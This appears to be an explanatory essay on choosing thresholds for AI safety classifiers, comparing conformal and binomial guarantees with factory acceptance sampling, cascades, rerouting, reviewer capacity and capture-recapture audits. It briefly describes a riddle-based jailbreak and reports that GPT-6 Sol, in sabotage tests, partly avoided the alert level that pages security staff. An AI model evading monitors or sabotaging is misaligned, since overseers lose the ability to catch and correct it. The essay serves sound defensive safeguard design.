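AI developers have plenty of harmless traffic but few harmful examples, so they often choose a threshold by its false alarm rate. They score a *calibration set* of labelled examples kept out of training and pick the threshold that flags an acceptable share of the harmless ones. The false alarm rate on live traffic can still be higher or lower than the rate on the calibration set. Two statistical rules put a proven limit on the live rate, and both work much like the sampling plans that factories use to accept or reject batches.

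### Aiming for one rate and getting another

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They set the thresholds of the first two so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then recorded how much production traffic each one refused.

| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% |
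| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from the December 2025 shadow deployment. All four are far below the now outdated 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system in 2025.

The first two systems had the same target on WildChat, yet one refused almost twice as much live traffic as the other. They protected different Claude models, so differences between their users may explain part of the gap. Sampling error probably explains little of it, because WildChat contains about a million conversations. But those conversations were with ChatGPT, and Claude's users may well ask for different things.

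A small difference in traffic can cause a gap like this. In the worked example, a threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The same threshold would flag 0.05% if live scores ran a fifth of a standard deviation below the calibration scores, and 0.19% if they ran the same amount above.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on a validation set, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The validation set contains only short prompts, while the test set adds long documents, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. The team kept the two sets different to avoid tuning the threshold to the kind of data they tested it on. This makes the estimated error rates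 less biased, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on them.

When setting thresholds for its most capable models, Anthropic now seems to consider first how dangerous a missed detection would be. It chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, though the model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

### A limit that holds on average

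Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply both statistical rules to a monitor that scores an answer repeatedly while a model writes it. As with a probe, one crossing of the threshold is enough to raise an alarm, so only the most suspicious score in the answer matters. The monitor has two risks:

- the false alarm risk, which is the probability that a harmless answer crosses the threshold at any point
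- the missed detection risk, which is the probability that a harmful answer never does

The first rule is called conformal risk control and comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Suppose the calibration set has *n* harmless answers and a given threshold flags *k* of them. To keep the false alarm risk at or below a target ε, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which

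(k/n) × n/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

which simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. Schirmer and colleagues use a score that falls as harm becomes more likely, so their version picks the highest threshold instead.

The added 1 stands for the next live answer, which the rule counts as a false alarm in advance. With 1,000 harmless answers and a 1% target, the rule allows 9 false alarms, because (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. If the next harmless answer comes from the same source as those 1,000, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The threshold sits just above the tenth-highest calibration score, so the new answer can cross it only by ranking in the top 10, which has a probability of 10/1,001. Allowing 10 false alarms, which is 1% of 1,000, would raise that probability to 11/1,001, which is over the target.

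A stricter target needs more examples. For a target of 0.1%, a threshold can pass the rule only if there are at least 999 harmless examples, even if it causes no false alarms.

This 1% limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so the threshold chosen from a particular set can exceed it. With 9 false alarms allowed in 1,000, there is about a 46% chance that the chosen threshold has a true false alarm rate above 1%.

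Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this kind of spread when they used the rule to limit the share of a growth that a program misses in images of the gut. They aimed to miss at most 10% and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread came from checking each result on only 781 images.

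The average also covers all kinds of harmless traffic, so a filter could meet a 1% limit overall and still block a fifth of harmless biology questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can meet several limits at once if the developer calculates a threshold for each and uses the most cautious one. For false alarms, that is the highest threshold, so protecting biologists this way would lower recall on all traffic. Using a separate threshold for each subject would avoid this, if the developer can reliably tell the subjects apart.

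### A limit with stated confidence

A company usually sets one threshold and keeps using it, so it may want a guarantee about that threshold as well as a good average. The second rule comes from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the true false alarm rate at each threshold. She then picks the lowest threshold such that the bound is within the target at that threshold and every higher one. With a 95% bound, there is at most a 5% chance that the true rate at the chosen threshold exceeds the target.

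Each answer is either flagged or not, so the developer can use the exact binomial bound. A threshold that flags *k* of *n* harmless examples passes if a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is the target, ε, would flag *k* or fewer at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, a threshold passes with up to 4 false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues use a more general bound that would allow only 3, but Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact bound for yes-or-no errors.

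| Target | Harmless examples | False alarms allowed, average rule | False alarms allowed, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | no threshold passes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 99 | 83 |

At a 0.1% target, the 95% rule needs at least 2,995 harmless examples with no false alarms, the same number a test needs to show 99.9% recall. In the worked example, with 3,000 harmless exchanges, just above that minimum, moving from the average rule to the 95% rule would typically reduce recall from about 81% to 69%. With 100,000, recall would fall by only about one percentage point. An AI company can easily collect that many harmless exchanges, so it has little reason to settle for the average rule.

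The allowed number of false alarms works like the acceptance number in Truett's sampling plan, which is the number of failures the plan allows. Here the lot is all the harmless traffic that the filter will see at a given threshold, and the 5% is the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a threshold that flags too much. The methods are similar partly because they share a history. Bates and colleagues trace theirs to the tolerance regions that statisticians developed in the 1940s.

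A factory tests one lot, whereas the developer tries many thresholds on the same examples and keeps the lowest that passes. Repeated attempts usually weaken a guarantee, but these don't because lowering the threshold can only raise the false alarm rate. The developer can end up with a true rate above 1% only if the threshold whose true rate is exactly 1% also passed, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The guarantee no longer holds if she retrains the classifier after a disappointing result and tries again on the same calibration set.

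### How the rules performed in tests

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the rules on mathematics, treating wrong answers as "harmful". Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Another model scored each step of their reasoning. Over ten runs, both rules kept false alarms within their limits. The average rule caught more wrong answers, as expected from its lower threshold. A more elaborate method, which learns how scores usually develop at each step, caught more errors in some cases but raised the alarm later. The simple thresholds typically caught an error about halfway through the answer.

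They then tested two sets of harmful conversations. The first, FineHarm, contains single exchanges. Its scores came from a small model trained on FineHarm's own training data to spot harm token by token, and recall was close to 1. The second contains longer conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Its scores came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and recall stayed below 0.8. False alarms stayed within the limit on both sets.

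The guarantee therefore doesn't cover how well a filter catches harm. We can't tell how much of the recall gap came from the special training, because the conversations differed too. An experiment on Mistral's mathematics answers gives a cleaner comparison. With the false alarm target near 30%, a model that scored each step of an answer caught over 90% of wrong answers. Using Mistral's own confidence in its words as the score, which takes almost no extra computation, caught about half. The targets in that experiment ran from 5% to 50%, so the results are weak evidence about recall at the 0.1% that Anthropic uses.

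In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the average rule on emails at a stricter target of 1%. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 how likely each email was to be phishing, although most of the unwanted emails in the data were spam rather than phishing. A threshold tuned on a validation set flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test set, four times the target. The average rule, calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

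This comparison probably makes the rule look more powerful than it is. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold that flagged at most 1% of those would almost never flag 4% of similar emails by chance. The more likely cause is that Claude gave only 11 different scores, and a threshold has to flag all the emails that share a score or none of them. A developer who checked how many validation emails her threshold flagged might well have noticed the problem without using a theorem.

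Some developers build safety filters by asking a general-purpose model to rate harm, which can produce coarse scores. With GPT-4o, which gave only 10 different values, the average rule reduced false alarms to 0.1% but also reduced recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. No available threshold brought false alarms closer to the target without exceeding it. Bista and colleagues got finer scores by adding randomness and averaging three runs, which gave 73.2% recall with 0.5% false alarms.

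They also varied the size of the calibration set, using BERT, an older language model they had trained for the task. With 100 legitimate emails, the false alarm rate averaged 0.6%, but the standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and they recommend using at least that many.

### Limiting the harm among exchanges that pass

A company that cares most about what gets through might limit the share of passed items that are harmful, as Messoudi and Mansar (2026) did in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. They studied models that return a score directly instead of writing text, and some more conventional classifiers. Their six datasets covered harmful prompts, attempts to hijack a model, unsafe behaviour by AI agents and irrelevant search results.

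The study compared three ways to choose a threshold, with limits from 5% to 50%. The naive method treats scores as true probabilities and sets the threshold equal to the limit. The empirical method finds a threshold that meets the limit on the calibration set. The certified method applies an exact binomial test at 90% confidence to one threshold after another, in an order fixed beforehand, and stops at the first failure. If no threshold passes, the system blocks everything.

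| Method | Settings with a measurable result | Over the limit on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42%) |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) |
| Certified | 153 | 12 (7.8%) |

The certified method found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At the strictest limit, 5%, it found one in only 10 of 47. Its guarantee covers the chance of choosing a bad threshold at all, so the fairest comparison counts all 282 settings. The certified method went over the limit in 12 of them, or about 4%, compared with 37% and 38% for the other two methods. It is clearly safer, although some of that safety comes from the settings where it found no acceptable threshold.

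The naive method could be too strict as well as too loose. At a 15% limit, the model Span-01 passed so many prompts on one dataset that 61% of those it passed were harmful. On a different dataset, the model Jev passed only 69% of harmless prompts, while the certified method could safely pass 97%.

Between a third and two-thirds of the items in these datasets belonged to the class the threshold was meant to stop. Harm is so much rarer in live traffic that a useful limit would have to be far below 5%. A company might want no more than 1 harmful exchange per million passed, which is a tenth of the base rate in the worked example. To show with 90% confidence that it met this limit, it would need about 2.3 million correctly labelled passed exchanges, none of them harmful.

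### Where the calibration examples come from

Both rules for false alarms require the calibration examples and the live harmless traffic to come from the same distribution. The classifier's training data can come from any distribution, as Bates and colleagues point out, so training on synthetic conversations is fine. But applying either rule to WildChat would not have closed the gap between Anthropic's target and its live rate.

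Strict targets are especially sensitive to this. Bista and colleagues note that if the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of *d* (the largest difference in probability they give to any event), the limit rises from ε to ε + *d*. If 1% of live harmless traffic were of a kind missing from the calibration set, a 0.1% limit would become 1.1%. In their test, BERT's false alarm rate on one collection of emails was 1.1% after calibration on the same collection and 2.1% after calibration on another.

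For false alarms, the remedy is to calibrate on recent live traffic, which a shadow deployment can collect. Harm is so rare that the company can treat every exchange as harmless, so it hardly needs labels. At worst, the few harmful exchanges make the threshold slightly too high. The company should avoid taking many exchanges from the same user, since near-copies add little evidence. Messoudi and Mansar kept only one document per search query for this reason.

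Misses are much harder to limit, although the mathematics is nearly the same. The developer scores *m* harmful examples and picks the highest threshold at which (missed examples + 1)/(m + 1) is within the target, or uses an upper confidence bound on the miss rate. Schirmer and colleagues tried both versions on the mathematics problems. Both kept misses within the target, but strict targets produced many false alarms. They know of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guarantees a limit on misses.

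Their experiment had plenty of wrong answers to calibrate on. To limit misses to 5% with 95% confidence, a company needs at least 59 harmful examples. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, it would have to label about 5.9 million random exchanges to find that many. It could use prompts from red-teamers instead, but the limit would then hold only for attackers who write the same kinds of prompts.

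## Second inspections and milder consequences for a flagged item

A single threshold with a single consequence forces a tradeoff between false alarms and escapes. Factories often ease this tradeoff by retesting doubtful items or by doing something cheaper with rejects than scrapping them. AI companies use both methods.

### Double sampling and retests

In double sampling, the inspector starts with a small sample and takes a second one only if the first leaves the lot in doubt. *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), from a US Department of Defense manual, covers lots of 401 to 10,000 items. The inspector tests 34 items, accepts the lot if none is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If she finds one, two or three defective items, she tests another 34 and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain no more than three.

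This plan passes about 9% of lots with 10% defects and more than 99% of lots with 1% defects. Lots with 1% defects usually pass on the first sample, so the inspector tests about 44 items per lot on average. A single sample would need 65 items to give about the same protection.

Chip makers apply a similar idea to individual items. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Digging Much Deeper With Unit Retest*, measuring a very weak signal accurately takes too long to be economical, so manufacturers use a quicker test, which some good chips fail, and then retest the failures.

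Suppose a quick test rejects 10% of good chips and catches 99% of bad ones. A batch has 9,900 good chips and 100 bad ones, and a chip ships as soon as it passes one test.

| Tests allowed | Good chips scrapped | Bad chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1 |
| 2 | 99 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |

Each retest removes nine-tenths of the remaining false alarms but lets another bad chip through, because a chip is accepted if it passes any one test. If the results are independent, *n* tests turn a false alarm rate of *F* into Fⁿ and a recall of *R* into Rⁿ.

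Missing one bad chip to save 89 good ones may be a good trade, but it gets worse when bad chips are hard to catch. A chip only just outside its limit might fail 60% of the time, and so would fail three tests in a row only 22% of the time. Iung, of the chip-design software company Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that a marginal chip that fails and then passes recovers "by chance", because the measurement isn't reproducible.

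A manufacturer can also retest the chips that passed and ship only those that pass twice. *Repetitive Testing Strategies When the Testing Process Is Imperfect* compares this policy with retesting rejects. In the example above, retesting the passed chips would almost eliminate escapes but raise the number of good chips scrapped from 990 to 1,881. A safety filter using this policy would also have to score nearly all traffic twice, whereas flagged exchanges are few, so rechecking them adds little compute.

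A classifier gives a flagged exchange much the same score the second time, so the second inspection has to use a different instrument.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

AI companies usually use a better classifier for the second inspection, one that takes more compute. A first classifier that takes little compute scores every exchange against a loose threshold, and the software sends any flagged exchange to the second. The user notices nothing unless the second classifier flags the exchange too, so the first can raise many false alarms without bothering anyone. Engineers call this a cascade.

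The system stops a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so

combined recall = R₁ × R₂

R₁ is the first stage's recall. R₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges that the first stage flagged, which may differ from its recall on all harmful exchanges.

Suppose a developer puts a classifier that uses little compute in front of the filter in the worked example and leaves the filter's threshold at 3.29. The first classifier flags 10% of harmless exchanges and 96 of the day's 100 harmful ones. The filter then flags 73 of those 96, a recall of 76%, so the combined recall is 0.96 × 0.76, or 73%.

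In a cascade, a harmful exchange escapes if either stage misses it, so the second stage can't recover what the first let through. Multiplying the stages' miss rates of 4% and 24% therefore gives the wrong escape rate, about 1%. That calculation would be right if the system stopped an exchange when either stage flagged it and the two stages' misses were independent.

The 73% figure assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the filter would also have missed the four exchanges that the first stage misses, combined recall stays at 76%. If the filter would have caught all four, recall falls to 72%. Adding a first stage can't raise recall above 76%, but a developer can spend the money it saves on a better second classifier.

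Multiplying the miss rates of two checks can overstate how much they catch together, even when either check can stop an exchange. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 74.9% of harmful prompts and 79.8% of harmful answers, and its overall recall was 80.6%. If overall recall counts every case that at least one check flagged, it would have been 94.9% had the misses been independent. The two checks seem to miss many of the same cases, and the prompt check adds less than one percentage point to the answer check's recall.

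### What the second stage saved Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues began with one classifier that read every exchange in full. For their first cascade, they added a smaller classifier that cost about a third as much to run as the second stage. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

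1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so loosening its threshold to send on 20% of traffic instead of 10% would raise the total by less than a quarter.

The new system cost 5.4 times less than the original classifier. Much of the saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which would have cut the cost threefold by itself. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

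The larger saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe on the model's activations, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so compute fell about eightfold, from 0.43 to roughly 0.055. This was about 40 times less than the original classifier used.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries |
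|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight dangerous questions. The savings don't appear to have weakened the protection, but the counts are too small to show that the probe improved it. If the last system were as easy to break as the one before it, red-teamers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one serious jailbreak about half the time. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system with the small classifier, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

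The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. These false flags would be a serious fault if the probe made the final decision, but in a first stage they mostly just add a little computation. Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of traffic after the probe had flagged 5.5%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

Cunningham and colleagues still use the probe in the second decision, averaging its score with the larger classifier's at weights of 55% and 45%. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's scores did. Averaging works better when the two scores are wrong on different exchanges, because one can offset the other's mistake.

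### OpenAI's topic filter and its pauses

OpenAI's first stage uses fast classifiers to detect whether a message is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, which is easier than detecting a jailbreak. A flag from any one of them sends the message to the second stage, a reasoning model trained to decide which category in OpenAI's list of threats an answer belongs to, if any. This model blocks high-risk answers.

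With this design, nearly every question from a biology student can reach the second stage without the student knowing. The design is weak against requests whose topic is hard to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues show an attack on an older Anthropic system in which a riddle about winter and the sea disguises a question about making hydrochloric acid. If a topic classifier didn't recognise the riddle as chemistry, the riddle would never reach the reasoning model.

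A second check also takes time, and a company can't take back text that the user has already read. This is why OpenAI's probes pause an answer instead of ending it. A false alarm at this stage only makes the user wait briefly, so OpenAI can set a much lower threshold for pausing an answer than for refusing one. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases and also passes worrying conversations to the reasoning model.

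### Scrap, rework or downgrade

A factory doesn't have to scrap everything that fails. In an inspection plan that Duffuaa and Khan describe, components can go to a rework station, which scraps some of them. If a chip fails at full speed, its maker can sell it as a slower, cheaper model.

Rerouting resembles this kind of downgrade. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged biology questions and some requests about developing AI models go to Opus 5. Requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic refuses some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

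The cost rule shows how far a milder consequence can lower the threshold. Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals of harmless exchanges, and that switching a harmless user to a weaker model does a tenth as much damage as a refusal. If switching replaces refusal, the best threshold in the worked example falls from 3.15 to 2.58. Recall rises from 80% to 92%, and the false alarm rate from 0.08% to 0.5%. Daily false alarms increase from about 8,100 to 50,000, but they do only as much damage as 5,000 refusals, so harmless users as a group are better off. Each day, 12 fewer harmful exchanges escape.

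This assumes that rerouting prevents as much harm as refusing. If the weaker model caused 90% of the harm that the stronger one would have, catching a harmful exchange would be worth only a tenth as much. That would exactly cancel the benefit of milder false alarms, and the best threshold would go back to 3.15. Rerouting therefore makes most sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable are meant to block that level of ability, and the Opus models have their own safety systems, which inspect the request again.

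Editing and retrying is closer to rework, but it also gives a rejected item another test. A student can reword a harmless question until it passes, and someone with a harmful question can do the same. If the filter caught 76% of harmful attempts and each attempt were independent, a person who tried three times would get through at least once 56% of the time.

Anthropic discourages repeated attempts by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. It does this for biology, AI development and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), where it says its false alarm rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point. Charging makes a false alarm worse for the user, so it makes sense to charge only where false alarms are rare.

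Companies can also vary the treatment by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers high-risk. The cost rule supports this because such accounts have a higher base rate of harmful exchanges. If 1 in 1,000 of an account's exchanges were harmful, the best threshold in the example would fall from 3.15 to 2.00.

OpenAI applies milder restrictions to people it has vetted. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security workers wider access, with which Astra completes 92% of test tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. Malicious users could do harm with some of those tasks, so OpenAI has to rely partly on vetting, instead of the filter, to prevent misuse.

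### Reviewers' time as a limit on the threshold

Human review can have mild consequences for users, but it is expensive, and a company can't expand it quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a time limit for reviewing the company's own AI agents. Activation classifiers check every token the models produce and send possible problems to increasingly expensive automated investigators. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

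OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the flag is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A harmful agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

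A time limit like this restricts how low the threshold can be set. One team that spends half an hour on each alert can handle at most 48 a day. If every flag from the invented filter went straight to that team, the threshold would have to be about 4.60, and recall would be only 27%. Under the cost rule, that threshold implies that a miss is only about three times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody would choose that ratio for a serious harm, but a company could end up with it by fixing the number of reviewers first.

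The practical limit is lower than 48, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. Even if they averaged one an hour, there would be a 39% chance of another arriving while the team was still working on the last. Chip makers have a similar problem. *Repetitive testing of multiple products with limited capacity*, by Ding, Greenberg and Matsuo, studies factories where test equipment is limited and the number of failed products varies widely.

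A company can hire more reviewers or put another automated check in front of them. Suppose the filter's threshold stays at 3.29 and an automated investigator clears 99% of the filter's false alarms while keeping 90% of its correct flags. Reviewers would then receive about 50 false alarms and 68 harmful exchanges a day. At half an hour each, that is 59 hours of work, which three teams working around the clock could probably manage, although they would sometimes fall behind. Recall would fall from 76% to 68% because the investigator would miss some of the harmful exchanges the filter had caught.

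The step that decides which alerts are urgent can also cause escapes. In tests where GPT-6 Sol tried to carry out sabotage, OpenAI found that the model had some success avoiding the priority level that pages the security team. A detector may have flagged the activity in such a case, but the alert is little help if nobody reviews it in time.

The default when reviewers run out of time also matters. Under OpenAI's rule, doubt leads to a pause, so an overworked team causes more false alarms. If the default were to let the activity continue, the same team would cause more escapes. Pausing by default is sensible for a company's own training runs, where the delays mostly affect the company itself. It would be harder to justify for millions of customers, who would be interrupted because the company had too few reviewers.

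Another solution is to let the user review the flag, as OpenAI does in some long agent sessions. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of users, who often know better than OpenAI's staff what they wanted the agent to do. User review can't work for misuse, because the reviewer would be the person who made the harmful request.

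## Finding and handling the harmful items that passed

Reviewers spend most of their time on exchanges that a filter has flagged, so they rarely see an escape, meaning a harmful exchange that passed. In the worked example, 24 harmful exchanges a day pass at a threshold of 3.29, and nothing in the company's records distinguishes them from the 10 million harmless ones. To find any of them, someone has to inspect traffic that has already passed. Factories, similarly, check samples from finished batches and investigate the escapes that customers report.

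### Judging a lot from a sample

Acceptance sampling, or lot sampling, is useful when checking every item would take too long or destroy the product. The US military developed the best-known sampling tables during the Second World War to inspect munitions. Below, *N* is the size of the lot, *n* is the size of the random sample, and *c* is the acceptance number, the largest number of bad items the sample can contain for the lot to pass.

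The buyer and the supplier choose *n* and *c* to suit two defect rates. Lots at the *acceptable quality level* (AQL) should nearly always pass, and lots at the *rejectable quality level* (RQL) should nearly always fail. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the standard choices are a producer's risk of 5% at the AQL and a consumer's risk of 10% at the RQL. The two levels have to differ because, as Truett points out, the two risks add up to 1 if a planner uses the same figure for both, so lowering one risk raises the other.

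The *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance of accepting a lot at each defect rate. For a lot with *D* bad items, it comes from counting the possible samples:

P(accept) = Σ C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from 0 to c

C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *D*. One plan in the textbook samples 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if at most 3 of the sampled items are bad.

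| Defect rate in the lot | Chance of acceptance | Average defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 73% | 1.26% |
| 3% | 41% | 1.07% |
| 4% | 19% | 0.67% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.34% |

The last column is the *average outgoing quality*. It assumes that the inspector checks every item in a rejected lot and replaces all the bad ones, including any in the sample:

average outgoing quality = P(accept) × defect rate × (N − n)/N

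Very bad lots come out cleaner than mediocre ones because inspectors check nearly all of them in full. The average share of bad items left after inspection is highest, at about 1.3%, when slightly more than 2% of incoming items are bad. A factory using this plan can therefore promise its customers an average of at most about 1.3% bad items without knowing how good its supplier is, as long as its inspectors recognise every bad item they check. But at a defect rate of 3%, they have to check an average of 643 items in each lot of 1,000.

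A larger sample makes the curve steeper, which separates good lots from bad ones more sharply. Using a stricter rule after a failure can also sharpen the separation somewhat, without testing more items. In one scheme from the textbook, the inspector always tests 20 items and normally accepts the lot if at most one is bad. After rejecting a lot, she accepts only samples with no bad items until a lot passes. In the long run she accepts about 92% of lots with 2% defects and 28% of lots with 8% defects. Under the normal rule alone, she would accept 94% and 52%.

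### What acceptance means for a single lot

The curve gives the probability of accepting a lot with a known defect rate, but a buyer knows that the lot passed and wants the probability that it is bad. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, propose adding this second probability to the ISO sampling standards. They apply the guide that engineers use for guard bands, treating the sample as a measurement of the lot's defect rate and random sampling variation as measurement uncertainty. Their calculation uses Bayes' rule, so it needs a prior, which can come from the supplier's record.

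One of the ISO plans that Göb and colleagues examine takes 80 items from a lot of 1,200, with an AQL of 1% and an acceptance number of 2. If the sample contains exactly two bad items, the lot passes, even though 2.5% of the sample is bad. The chance that more than 1% of this lot is bad is about 95% if the buyer knows nothing about the supplier, and still about 60% if the supplier's defect rate has averaged 0.3%. Göb and colleagues find that with the smallest samples, this chance is close to 1 for a lot that only just passes.

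The plan is lenient because its designers wanted lots at the AQL to pass about 95% of the time. Much of the buyer's protection comes from switching rules like the one above, and a buyer who ignores them loses it. An AI company that audits its traffic once and finds nothing alarming is in a similar position.

### Why a random audit fails when harm is rare

Suppose the company treats a day's passed traffic as a lot and has reviewers read 10,000 exchanges chosen at random. The sample contains 0.024 escapes on average, so it has a 97.6% chance of containing none. Finding none shows, with 95% confidence, only that the day's traffic contains fewer than about 3,000 escapes, when the actual number is 24. Since the filter catches 76 harmful exchanges a day, the company couldn't rule out a recall as low as 2.5%.

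The audit is weak evidence even when combined with a prior. If managers initially thought that 24 and 240 escapes a day were equally likely, a clean sample of 10,000 should lower their probability for 240 only from 50% to 45%.

To pass days with 24 escapes and fail days with 240, at the usual risks of 5% and 10%, reviewers would need to read about 222,000 exchanges a day and allow at most two escapes in that sample. At five minutes per exchange, that is 18,500 hours of work a day, and labelling mistakes would still greatly outnumber the real escapes.

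Factories can use small samples because they usually worry about defect rates of a percent or so. A manufacturer would need huge samples too if its defects were as rare as misuse of an AI model. Random audits of AI traffic are still worth doing for common problems, such as false alarms or mild policy violations, but a clean result is almost no evidence about catastrophic misuse.

### Reading what scored just below the threshold

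Reviewers find far more escapes if they sample from the range of scores where escapes are likely. In the worked example, about 57,000 passed exchanges a day score between 2.5 and 3.29, and about 17 of them are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 from this band contains about 3 escapes on average, roughly 126 times as many as a sample of the same size from all passed traffic. Reviewers who check the whole sample have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

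They can also estimate the total number of escapes in the band. They read about one exchange in 5.7, so three finds suggest around 17 escapes, though with so few finds the 95% range runs from about 4 to 50. Repeating the audit every day for a month would narrow the range considerably.

To catch people rather than estimate a rate, reviewers should read the 10,000 passed exchanges with the highest scores, which contain about 9 escapes. A company could do this with a fairly small team and use the escapes they find to train the next version of the classifier.

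Neither audit gives any information about harm that the classifier scores low. About 7 of the 24 escapes in the example score below 2.5, and the real number could be much higher. Suppose a jailbreak adds 20 harmful exchanges a day whose scores follow the harmless curve. Recall would then fall from 76% to 63%, but only about one of these exchanges would land in the band every nine days, so the audit's result would hardly change. A company that audited only near the threshold would keep improving its classifier on requests that the classifier already scores fairly high.

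### A second detector

To find harm that the filter scores low, the company needs a detector that uses different evidence. Suppose a second detector catches half of all harmful exchanges, whatever the filter's score, and flags 0.01% of harmless ones. In a day's passed traffic, it flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges and 12 of the 24 escapes. Reviewers can read these in about 84 hours, compared with more than 830 hours for the audit that found three escapes.

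This detector doesn't need to work in real time, so it can be slower than the live filter. It can also use information the filter didn't have, such as the account's other conversations, which OpenAI's offline monitors already examine. A detector trained on the same examples as the filter would be much less useful, because it would probably miss the same exchanges.

The two detectors can also help to estimate how much harm gets past both of them. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, the second batch probably contains about half of all the fish. With *n₁* in the first catch, *n₂* in the second and *m* in both,

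estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the example, the filter catches 76 harmful exchanges. If the company runs the second detector over all its traffic, including what the filter flagged, the detector catches 50, including 38 that the filter also caught. The estimated total number of harmful exchanges is 76 × 50 / 38, or 100, which is correct. The company has found 88 of them and can infer that about 12 more got past both detectors. An estimate from one day's counts would be uncertain by about 10 in either direction.

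The method assumes that the detectors miss harmful exchanges independently. If some exchanges are hard for both to catch, the overlap will be too large and the estimate will be too low. Suppose 47 of the second detector's 50 catches were also among the filter's 76. The formula then gives about 81 harmful exchanges, of which the company has already found 79. The company would conclude that only 2 had escaped both detectors, when the true number was 21.

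A company could easily make this mistake with real safeguards. The prompt and answer checks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor seem to miss many of the same cybersecurity cases. If their overall recall of 80.6% counts every case that either check caught, capture-recapture would estimate 80.7 harmful cases for every 100 actually in the test. A company that relied on this estimate would think the checks had missed almost nothing, when they had missed nearly one harmful case in five.

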